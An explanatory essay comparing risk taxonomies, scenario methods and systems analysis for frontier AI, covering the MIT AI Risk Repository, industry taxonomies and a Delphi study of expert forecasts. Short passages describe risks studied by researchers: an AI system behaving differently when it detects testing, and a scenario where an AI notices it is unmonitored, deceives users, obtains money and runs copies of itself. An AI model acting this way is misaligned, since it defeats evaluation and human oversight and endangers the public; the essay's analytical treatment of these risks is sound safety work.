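# Comparing risk-management methods for frontier AI: taxonomies, scenarios and systems analysis

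## Risk, hazards and the stages of risk management

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build. Risk management for these systems means identifying what harm they could cause, estimating how likely and how severe it would be, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and reducing it if it is not. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have done this for decades, and most of the general methods available for AI come from industries like theirs.

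The methods compared here fall into three families. Risk taxonomies sort dangers into categories. Scenario methods follow a chain of events from a cause to a harm. Systems methods study how people, rules and machines together keep a process safe, and how that arrangement can fail. It is hard to discuss what a developer or regulator can learn from each family without a few terms that safety engineers use more strictly than other people do.

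### The vocabulary

Take a car ferry that crosses a cold strait several times a day. Cars drive on through a large door in the bow, and a deckhand shuts the door before the ship sails.

The water is a hazard, which means a potential source of harm. Harm is damage to people, property, institutions or the environment, and on a ferry it is mainly passengers drowning. An event is something that happens, or something that should happen but doesn't, which here is that nobody shuts the door. A control is a measure that changes the risk or holds it steady, such as a lamp on the bridge that shows whether the door is shut, or a rule against sailing until the lamp is green. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard that practitioners call ISO 31000, warns in its definition of a control that it may not have the effect people intend or assume, as would happen if the lamp's bulb were dead.

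Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It can change a great deal while the hazard stays the same. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the example of crossing the ocean, which is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. They wrote this as a rough equation, risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, which shows why more safeguards can shrink a risk but never bring it to zero. Awareness counts as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it.

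International standards bodies define risk in two ways. In ISO 31000, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. For the ferry company, this includes both a sinking and a warm summer that might double ticket sales. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards and usually called Guide 51, defines risk more narrowly as the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm. Guide 51 also breaks the probability into parts, and a control can act on any of them. On the ferry, the parts are how many people are aboard and how often, how frequently the ship sails with an open door, and what chance the crew then has of turning back or launching the boats.

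The difference between ISO 31000's and Guide 51's definitions of risk matters most when the people who run a risk are not the people who would suffer from it. A well-insured ferry company with purely financial objectives might lose little from a sinking, but its insurance doesn't change the risk as Guide 51 defines it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) prefer Guide 51 in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* because the risks of advanced AI reach well beyond the company that develops it. ISO 31000 is still the usual source for the order of the stages of risk management, though its wording may change because ISO has drafted a third edition since confirming the 2018 text in 2023.

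### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick, whose examples come largely from nuclear power, held that a risk analysis is an answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events then becomes a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

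Leave out the probabilities and what remains, the pairs of scenario and damage, is their formal definition of a hazard.

Here is such a list for the ferry, with invented numbers.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance × deaths | Chance of at least this many deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A passenger falls on the car deck | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01101 |
| The ship hits another in fog | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.00101 |
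| The ship sails with an open door and capsizes | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

People often define risk as probability times consequence. By that rule the three lines are the same risk, at a hundredth of a death a year each, and hardly anyone who has to run a ferry would agree. Kaplan and Garrick thought the rule misleading for just this reason and wanted "probability and consequence" instead. The last column, which adds up the chances from the bottom of the table, is what they would plot. It gives a curve of how likely the damage is to reach any given size, and for them the risk is the curve, not its average. (Strictly they wanted a family of curves, because the analyst is also unsure which curve is the right one.)

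One objection is that the list of scenarios is never complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known analysis of nuclear accidents, worried less about the scenarios it listed than about those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point but denied that it settled the case against reactors, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding a line called "other" to the table and estimating its probability. That estimate can always draw on the fact that nothing in the "other" line has happened yet. This is useful evidence for a ferry route with fifty years of crossings, but much weaker evidence for a technology a few years old.

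They also distinguished frequency from probability, since people often use the word "probability" for both. A frequency, such as the share of crossings on which the door stayed open, is counted from repeated trials. A probability is a degree of belief, which people can hold even when there are no trials to count. Nearly all numerical estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are probabilities in this sense.

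### From planning to mitigation

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

During planning, the ferry company decides whether to manage risk for the ship alone or for the harbour too, and how much risk it will accept. It decides this early so that nobody can change the limit after seeing the results.

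Identification means finding and describing the risks. On a car ferry, staff list them by inspecting the ship, reading accident reports and talking to the deckhands. Under Guide 51, the list should cover risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use the supplier didn't intend but could easily have predicted, such as passengers staying in their cars during the crossing.

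Analysis means working out how an item on the list would come about, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For the ship, this includes finding out how often it has left with the door ajar and how quickly water spreads across a car deck that has no walls to stop it.

Risk evaluation compares the estimated risk with the limit of what is tolerable. Some industries express this limit as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, so people have to decide on a limit rather than measure it. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead,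 which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra safeguards. These thresholds do not directly express a likelihood of harm.

If the risk is too high, the company mitigates it, and Guide 51 ranks the options. The first is safe design, such as a hull with no door near the waterline. The second is guards and protective devices, such as a switch that keeps the engines off while the door is open. The last is information for users, such as a safety notice on the wall. Safe design ranks first because guards break or people get around them, and people ignore notices, while a hull built without a door stays that way. The company then assesses the ship again, partly because a new measure can introduce a new hazard. The risk that remains is called the residual risk.

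Terms differ slightly between standards. Guide 51 includes identification in analysis, and ISO 31000 uses "treatment" where others use "mitigation". Treatment is broader because it includes passing the risk to someone else, for instance by buying insurance. Ziosi and colleagues chose "mitigation" to exclude such options, which don't reduce the harm itself.

### Where the three families fit

A taxonomy mainly helps with identification. If the ferry's dangers are sorted under sea, ship, crew, cargo and passengers, someone may notice that nobody has asked what the lorries are carrying. The categories do not show how likely each danger is or how one leads to another, so people combine taxonomies with tools for the later stages. A Delphi study, which surveys experts anonymously over several rounds with feedback between rounds, can supply likelihoods for the analysis. A risk matrix, a grid that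 rates each risk by bands of likelihood and severity, helps with evaluation.

Scenario methods begin in identification and continue into analysis. In the ship example, the door stays open, the bow wave pushes water onto the car deck, the water runs to one side, and the ship capsizes. Writing out these steps lets the company see where a control might interrupt them. If it also estimates the likelihood and harm of the steps, the scenario becomes a risk model. Touzet and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, argue that both scenarios and estimates are necessary, because estimates alone cannot give a comprehensive picture and someone who must trade one risk against another gets little help from scenarios without estimates.

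Systems-based hazard analysis also belongs mainly to the analysis stage, but it examines the controls. Suppose the door works, the lamp works and everyone is awake. The captain, who has a timetable to keep, hears nothing from the car deck and assumes the door is shut. The deckhand assumes the captain checks the lamp. The ship sails with its door open, even though nothing has broken. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for ways in which control over a process can become unsafe like this. It usually produces a list of new constraints to impose, so it leads directly to mitigation.

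### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Guide 51's procedure begins by identifying the likely users and the intended use. A general-purpose AI model, unlike a ferry, has no single use, so these steps have no natural end. What a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Other companies also adapt models and build them into their own products, which makes it unclear who counts as the maker or the user, and whose assessment should cover what. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

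Ferry operators can also study a long history of wrecks. AI incident databases exist, but many of them depend on voluntary reports, so they may include the incidents that drew attention and miss the most likely or most severe ones. There is no record of the worst outcomes. Many of the controls also lack a long record, because developers invented them recently and few have been used for years in real conditions.

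Touzet and colleagues stress that AI developers have no blueprint showing what each part of a model does, as a naval architect has for a ship, because a model's internal structure comes from fitting an enormous number of variables to data. This makes it harder to apply any technique that relies on analysing how each component could fail. It also makes test results less informative, since a model's behaviour in the laboratory is an uncertain guide to its behaviour with real users or among other AI systems.

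A model's risks can also change after it is assessed. Developers often assess a model early in its life, but many harms appear only after others have used it at scale. Better tools or more computing power can make the same model more capable than it was when tested.

Finally, an AI system, unlike a ferry, might be able to detect when it is being tested. Ziosi and colleagues claim only that increasingly capable systems might undermine the accuracy of assessments, particularly when they act as agents that carry out tasks on their own. The tests already have more ordinary faults, such as results that vary widely with small changes in the wording of a prompt. But if a system can behave differently under test, a good result is weaker evidence than a clean ship inspection, and running the same test more often would not fix that.

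### The 2023 review that graded the methods

The comparison of these families of methods for AI goes back largely to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023). The two researchers, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wanted to know which established techniques AGI companies, those that aim to build AI as good as or better than humans at a wide variety of cognitive tasks, could borrow to assess catastrophic risks. By catastrophic they loosely meant harm on the scale of several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order.

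Koessler and Schuett started from IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques. The summary in IEC's *Risk assessment standards* has about forty entries, including taxonomies, the Delphi technique, scenario analysis and risk matrices. They then added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which brought the total to more than a hundred.

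The authors used four criteria to narrow the list of techniques. A technique had to apply to risks to society, not only to a business, and it had to account for low-probability, high-impact events. The authors excluded techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, because they saw no routine task at an AI company where a mistake could cause a catastrophe. They also excluded many techniques for hardware reliability. Both exclusions were provisional. For example, the authors would reconsider the first if employees had to oversee a dangerous AI system.

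Of the remaining techniques, they favoured those that can handle complex interactions between events, bring together people with different knowledge, and give some clarity about the future. They preferred qualitative techniques but kept a few quantitative ones. Where several techniques were much alike, they picked one, leaving ten in total.

| Technique | Stage | Grade in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
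| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Identification | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Identification | Recommended |
| Fishbone method (works back from a risk to its causes) | Identification | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Analysis | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping (a group draws how events influence one another) | Analysis | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis (causes, consequences and controls around one event) | Analysis | Recommended |
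| Cross-impact analysis (how one event changes the odds of others) | Analysis | Encouraged |
| STPA | Analysis | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Evaluation | Strongly recommended |
| Checklists | Evaluation | Encouraged |

These grades are the 2023 judgement of two reviewers, Koessler and Schuett, who drew on experience in other industries and did not test the techniques at an AI company. The grades also reflect more than how much a technique reveals, and STPA is the clearest case. IEC 31010 does not list STPA. Koessler and Schuett added it because it deals with complex interactions, which was one of their criteria, but still placed it in the lowest band. They said they were cautious because it takes time to learn and apply, and they advised companies to begin with the simpler bow tie and keep STPA for complicated problems. Yet they also warned that a bow tie ignores interactions between causes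 and is unsuitable for problems such as competition between AI companies. A developer with more time, or more at stake, could reasonably rank STPA above the bow tie.

Koessler and Schuett said that the ten techniques would not be enough and that companies also needed ones made for AI, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Later work gives reason to question the selection of techniques as well as their grades. The 2023 review set aside fault trees and event trees, diagrams that break an accident into yes-or-no steps, as probably too simple on their own for catastrophic risks from AI. Two years later, Touzet and colleagues were adapting both for advanced AI, with a focus on numerical estimates.

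## Risk taxonomies and what sorting can show

A risk taxonomy is a structured set of categories for sorting risks. If a ferry's crew write down a galley fire, fog, a drunk passenger and a lorry full of petrol, they have a plain list. It becomes a taxonomy once they choose headings and decide what belongs under each, for example by putting the galley fire and the lorry together under "fire". Not every published list of AI risks is a taxonomy. Koessler and Schuett note that OpenAI explicitly did not intend the list of risks in its 2023 GPT-4 system card, a document about the model's safety, as one.

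A risk register is an organisation's own record of the risks it has identified. Every ferry in a country could use the same taxonomy, but each would need its own register. Ziosi and colleagues want the register to also state the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used, and any changes since the last version.

Risk managers also distinguish typologies, which are based on concepts, from taxonomies, which are based on data. Koessler and Schuett's example of a typology is aviation's scheme for human mistakes, which divides their causes into hidden conditions in the system and unsafe acts by individuals, and divides unsafe acts into errors and violations. Their example of a taxonomy is the international classification of viruses, which is based on what virologists have found about each virus's genome, structure and replication. Many schemes mix concepts and data, and people tend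 to call all of them taxonomies.

For AI, the distinction shows how much evidence supports a category. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes, so any classification of them rests on reasoning about what could happen. Some data exist on what might lead to one, such as how AI systems fail or how people trick them into giving forbidden answers. Koessler and Schuett therefore think typologies suit the catastrophes and taxonomies suit their sources.

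### What to sort by

Ideally, the categories do not overlap, so each risk belongs to only one and people can compare the number of risks in each. The categories should also cover every kind of risk, so that someone who has worked through them all knows that no kind has been missed.

Crude categories can easily cover every case without overlapping. For example, "intentional" and "unintentional" cover every incident on the ferry, but they don't help the crew decide what to inspect. Finer categories are more useful, but they produce more borderline cases.

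Someone also has to choose what to sort by. The crew could sort dangers by where they start, who causes them, whether anyone intends them, when in the voyage they occur, or what injury results. Sorting by place gives the engineer a list for each deck, while sorting by injury helps the first-aider decide what to stock. AI taxonomies differ in the same way. The most general typology that Koessler and Schuett describe sorts catastrophic AI risks roughly by intent, into misuse, accidents and structural risks (those that come from economic and political forces). Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy sorts by timing and cause, and others sort by type of harm.

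Sorting scenarios by two properties at once produces a grid, which can reveal gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind sorted published scenarios about misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not want) by the technical source of the misalignment and by the path from there to catastrophe. Some combinations had no scenario. An empty cell may mean that the combination is impossible or that nobody has thought of it yet, and the grid doesn't show which.

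There seems to be no natural classification scheme. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) set out to classify 831 safeguards against AI risks. The researchers tried sorting them by stage of risk management, stage of the AI system's life, actor, risk addressed, and whether the safeguard acted on technology or on people. They settled on a mixture of two of these and thought the others might also have worked. Sixteen safeguards fitted none of the categories. The team had aimed for breadth and admitted that this made the categories less coherent.

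### How the MIT AI Risk Repository was built

The same MIT group maintains a much larger classification of the risks themselves. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected other people's taxonomies, copied out the risks and sorted them again. Their March 2026 version covers 74 documents and 1,725 risks. It is a taxonomy in the strict sense because it comes from data, but the data are texts, many of which are based on concepts.

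The search began in April 2024 with Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. Together with later citation searches and experts' suggestions, it produced 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, software that learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, having screened 7,945, and excluded the other 9,343 unread.

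The reviewers checked this procedure against four key papers they already knew the software should find. The software had placed one of them several thousand records further down. After they switched to a different machine-learning model, the missing paper appeared within the first two records. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers already knew to look for that paper.

The team then assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose a broad classification of AI risks, which ruled out work on a single industry or kind of risk. Experts have since recommended 122 more documents, of which 31 qualified.

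The team copied the risk categories and subcategories from each document, keeping the original wording where possible. The figure of 1,725 therefore counts entries, not different dangers. For example, a framework's "privacy risks" category and its subcategory about leaking sensitive information can both be entries, and other frameworks that mention privacy add more. The documents also include frameworks from 2021, 2022 and 2023 with the same first author, Laura Weidinger of DeepMind.

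Slattery and colleagues found that some frameworks described how a risk comes about and others described the resulting harm. No single scheme could cover both, so they built two. For each, they took an existing taxonomy, tried to sort a batch of entries with it, changed the categories to account for entries that didn't fit, and repeated this until the categories stopped changing.

The Causal Taxonomy started from Yampolskiy's and asks three questions about each risk.

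| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who or what causes it? | Humans, 38% | AI, 42% | 20% |
| Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes (intentional), 35% | No (unintentional), 35% | 30% |
| When does it occur? | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | 25% |

"Other" covers cases that are unclear or that fit both answers. This keeps the answers from overlapping, but between a fifth and nearly a third of the risks end up in "Other".

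The Domain Taxonomy started from Weidinger's 2022 classification of language model risks, which had six areas. The risks that most often did not fit these areas were failures of the AI system itself, attacks on AI systems, and problems of competition and governance. Slattery and colleagues ended up with seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks | Share of documents |
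| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

Eighty-seven percent of the entries fit this scheme. The rest lacked detail or did not describe a risk, such as a heading that read only "Governance - Regulation". A single reviewer coded each entry and discussed it with the team when necessary. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way, so differences of a point or two between categories mean little.

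The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown quickly. Its *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the first release, in August 2024, had about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks. Three later releases raised the number of frameworks to 56, 65 and then 74. The additions in December 2025 include frameworks on robots and on AI systems that carry out scientific research.

### Two taxonomies with narrower purposes

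The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how these companies choose the risks for their safety frameworks, the published rules by which they assess and limit severe risks from their models. The Forum wants a short list, whereas Slattery and colleagues included every risk their sources described in enough detail.

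A risk belongs on the list if it has four features. The AI model must add to the danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines make possible. The harm must be severe and large-scale, such as tens of billions of dollars of damage. There must be a credible path to that harm, even an unlikely one. The harm must also be one that could happen suddenly or be irreversible.

Three domains pass: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which covers AI acting against human intentions and AI rapidly improving itself. Every member's framework includes at least two of the three.

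Within a domain, companies use threat modelling, a technique from cybersecurity and national security, to narrow a broad catastrophic context to a specific outcome. They might start from the use of a chemical weapon and arrive at an AI model that helps people of low or moderate skill make a known one. Helping highly skilled people create a new biological weapon is a separate outcome. This detail matters because a company can test whether its model helps a novice make a known weapon, but can't test for "weapons" in general.

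The drawback is that the companies judge how severe and credible a risk is before they analyse it closely, so a risk that nobody yet finds credible may never get an analysis. The Forum's partial answer is that some developers also research emerging risks, which they can then check against the four features. Slow harms are a harder case. If AI gradually concentrated power in a few hands, the change might be irreversible without ever being sudden. It could arguably pass all four tests, and yet it has no obvious place in the three domains. (The EU has its own list of systemic risks, which is a matter of law and not of company policy.)

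Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, built their taxonomy from eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies, mostly lists of what customers may not do. They went through the policies line by line, extracted every named risk by hand, and merged those that differed only in wording. They grouped the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 categories, then 16, then four. For instance, "operational misuses" includes "automated decision making", "advice in heavily regulated industries" and the unsafe autonomous operation of systems, and is itself part of "system and operational risks".

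A company can use a taxonomy like this to see what its rivals and regulators already prohibit, but not everything in it is necessarily dangerous. Zeng and colleagues point out that the Chinese entries include "subverting state power", and that forcing companies to prevent this amounts to censorship. The number of categories also doesn't show how broad the taxonomy is. When Slattery and colleagues coded its 314 risks for their repository, the risks fell into 11 of 24 subdomains, and none fell into the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations. That makes sense, because a policy that lists what customers may not do has little reason to mention an AI system that pursues goals of its own. Zeng and colleagues had also deliberately excluded the companies' safety frameworks, which track dangerous abilities in areas such as biology.

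### A biological weapon in two categories

If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, the case fits two subdomains of the MIT scheme equally well. The description of subdomain 4.2, on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, includes using AI to develop biological weapons. That of subdomain 7.2, on AI with dangerous capabilities, includes weapons development and allows for malicious people who exploit the AI.

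The domains overlap because the scheme sorts risks by more than one thing. The fourth domain is defined by who is misusing the AI, and the seventh by what is wrong with the AI or dangerous about it. A biological attack with AI help needs both a malicious person and a capable model, so it fits both domains.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their domains overlap, but they code each entry under "the single most relevant category", based on how the source presented the risk. The same danger can therefore be coded differently depending on how it is worded. A sentence about terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen would probably go under 4.2, while a sentence about a model that can guide someone through designing one would probably go under 7.2. The repository's entries for *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues about dangerous capabilities,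 are split between these two subdomains.

Splitting weapons and dangerous capabilities between subdomains 4.2 and 7.2 affects the ranking. Each subdomain holds 5% of the repository's risks, behind exposure to toxic content and lack of capability or robustness, at 8% each. If Slattery and colleagues had combined the two, the resulting category would hold about 10% and rank first. Neither figure measures how much attention biological weapons get, because 4.2 also includes malware and 7.2 also includes deception.

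The shares of documents that mention each subdomain can't simply be added, because one document can mention several. Subdomain 4.2 appears in 60% of the documents and 7.2 in 26%, but 13 documents mention both, so about two thirds mention at least one, rather than 86%.

How a risk is phrased also affects its classification in the Causal Taxonomy, where a terrorist with a chatbot counts as a human cause and a model with dangerous knowledge may count as an AI cause. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for the human share of risks and technical standards for the AI share. This division is doubtful for a biological attack, because the same attack could fall into either share.

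Listing the risk in both places would help a reader who looks in only one of them, but it makes adding up unsafe. Say a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe from category A within ten years, and also 2% for category B. (These numbers are invented.) The chance of at least one is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the two categories describe the same catastrophes, the combined probability is 2%. If no catastrophe belongs to both and the two never happen together, it is 4%. The forecaster can't choose between these figures without knowing how much the categories overlap, and the taxonomy doesn't provide that information. Kaplan and Garrick's curve adds up the chances of separate scenarios, so it also requires knowing how much they overlap.

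The Forum's scheme handles the ordinary case better, because a biological weapon belongs under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats whoever makes it. But if an AI system made the weapon in pursuit of its own goals, the case would also fit under autonomous behaviour. Using three broad domains reduces disputes about where a risk belongs but doesn't eliminate them.

### The case for taxonomies

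One argument for taxonomies is that they give people a shared vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government spying on its citizens. A company that promises to address privacy risks might mean only one of these, and numbered subdomains let it specify which.

Other projects already use the MIT categories in this way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that shows the risks, recorded incidents and governance documents for each subdomain side by side. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) maps more than 1,000 governance documents to a set of taxonomies, including one of AI risks. How well the vocabulary works depends on whether different people apply it in the same way, and nobody has yet tested this for the repository.

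Taxonomies also reduce blind spots, and the evidence for this is fairly good. The median document in the repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20. A developer that relied on one typical framework would not be prompted to consider most of the risks that appear in the others.

A typology can help people identify risks that nobody has listed. In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues classified global catastrophes by the system they damage, how they spread and why people fail to stop them. The only AI catastrophe they mentioned was weaponisation. Koessler and Schuett recombined the categories and derived another, in which food supplies come to depend entirely on AI systems and break down because people trust machines too much.

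The last argument is that taxonomies supply questions that other methods then have to answer. A checklist needs a set of items, and a scenario exercise needs a set of forces to combine. *AIR 2024* became the basis of *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a benchmark for the safety of AI models. The MIT categories provided the structure for a study in which 272 experts gave forecasts. Another taxonomy lists aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, that serve as starting points for a hazard analysis.

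### Objections and replies

Ziosi and colleagues warn that a taxonomy can give a misleading sense of completeness where there are no data to check it against. A company that has reviewed all 24 subdomains of the MIT Domain Taxonomy, for example, may think it has considered every risk. Koessler and Schuett accept that a taxonomy will almost certainly miss something. They advise companies to keep at least two complementary typologies of catastrophic risks and several taxonomies of each source of risk, and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months. This helps only if the classifications are independent. The MIT Domain Taxonomy grew out of Weidinger's, so checking one against the other would give a company less protection than it seems. Pairing the MIT taxonomy with one that sorts risks differently, such as by stage of development, would probably reveal more.

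Another objection is that categories leave out how a harm comes about and how likely it is. The Causal Taxonomy partly addresses this by recording who or what causes a risk, whether the outcome is intended and when it occurs. But "human, intentional, after deployment", the most common combination in the repository at 18% of risks, covers both a forged essay and a nerve gas attack, and it doesn't include the steps that a safeguard could interrupt. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood or severity and leave estimating them to later research. That is a fair reply as long as nobody treats the number of entries as a measure of either. Exposure to toxic content, for example, has more entries than weapons and mass harm, but the counts don't show which is worse.

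Sorting also separates risks that act together, and this objection seems harder to answer. According to Slattery and colleagues, the worst scenarios involving dangerous capabilities probably need several at once. An AI system might notice that nobody is monitoring it, deceive its users, persuade one of them to give it money, and spend the money on computers to run copies of itself. A taxonomy can list each of these abilities without showing that the combination is much more dangerous than any one of them alone.

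Competition between developers could make many other risks more likely, from security flaws to misaligned AI, if a company cuts corners to stay ahead. It looks minor in the repository because it accounts for about 1% of the entries. The repository has a subdomain for risks that arise when several AI systems interact, but this doesn't show how risks in the other categories affect one another. Koessler and Schuett suggest following up with causal mapping, in which people draw arrows between events from the taxonomy to show which causes which.

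The MIT categories come from past writing, so they reflect what authors chose to write about. Only 3% of the documents mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting. These figures may reflect neglect or the newness of the topics, but they aren't evidence that the risks are small. To address this, the team updates the repository through two reviews a year and a public form for suggestions. This shortens the delay before new risks are added, although a risk still has to appear in somebody's framework first.

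Building a taxonomy from events avoids some of this dependence on other people's frameworks. Li and colleagues built theirs, which the MIT AI Risk Repository added in December 2025, from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI. Its categories reflect things that have happened, though incident records usually have gaps. People still have to reason from concepts about catastrophes without precedent, as Koessler and Schuett did with the food supply.

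## Expert forecasts for each category of risk

Experts can estimate the likelihood of a risk category such as "weapons and cyberattacks" only after someone has specified what the category includes, how much harm must occur, by what date, and what governments and companies are assumed to do in the meantime. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, specified these points for all 24 subdomains of the MIT Domain Taxonomy and put the resulting questions to 272 experts.

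An expert on the weapons category read its definition, imagined a particular future, and divided 100 points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (level 1) to catastrophic (level 5). Suppose one expert puts 80 points on level 2 and 20 on level 5, while another puts 40 on level 2 and 60 on level 3. Both averages are 2.6, but only the first expert sees any chance of catastrophe, at one in five. If each could name only the most likely level, the first would choose 2 and the second 3, so the first would seem less worried.

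### Asking in rounds

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method of anonymous rounds. Its first uses were military, and people now use it mostly for forecasting.

A ferry company might ask a captain, a deckhand, an engineer and a harbour inspector how likely the ship is to sail with its bow door open at least once in the next five years. In the first round, each answers alone and gives reasons. The captain says 1% and the deckhand 30%. The organiser then sends everyone all the answers and reasons, without names. The captain learns that the lamp on the bridge sometimes turns green before the door has locked, and raises his estimate to 15%. The deckhand learns that the others took "open" to mean wide open, while he had counted every gap, and lowers his to 20%. The process repeats until the answers agree or stop changing, usually after two to four rounds.

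Part of the original gap came from a misunderstanding about a word, which the rounds cleared up. The rest came from real differences in what people knew or believed, and some of those remain. Anonymity removed the pressure that, in an ordinary meeting, might have made the deckhand hesitate to contradict the captain and the captain hesitate to change his mind in front of the crew.

A one-off survey would have ended with the estimates of 1% and 30%. In a forecasting tournament, the organisers also ask questions whose answers will become known, and later score the forecasters against events. Over many questions, they learn who forecasts well. A Delphi study has no scoring, so researchers can use it on questions that may never have a clear answer, but they may also never find out whether the panel was right.

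There is good evidence that the Delphi method is accurate for modest tasks. Koessler and Schuett cite a 1999 finding by Rowe and Wright that Delphi panels were usually more accurate on known quantities and near-term forecasts than both the average of individual answers and an unstructured group discussion. Their accuracy depends heavily on how much detail participants exchange between rounds. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of long-run accuracy, a 30-year exercise on the American mental health profession in which participants correctly judged whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. They warn that expert forecasting is especially hard for unprecedented events, which include every AI catastrophe.

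### The 272-expert study

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three. To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies.

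Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Between rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers and one another's anonymous comments, along with summaries.

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them give an idea of how it worked.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
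| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
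| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion and above | Global democratic collapse |

Each expert filled in the scale for two assumed futures. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

With business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The five risks with the highest average severity are listed below.

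| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

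The intervals show roughly how much the average might have moved if Saeri and colleagues had drawn a different group of similar experts, not how far such experts may be from the truth. They overlap so much that the order of the five means little. Ranking by chance of catastrophe would also change the order, putting misaligned AI, at roughly 17%, ahead of false information.

Competition between developers is among the experts' five most severe risks, although it has few entries in the MIT repository.

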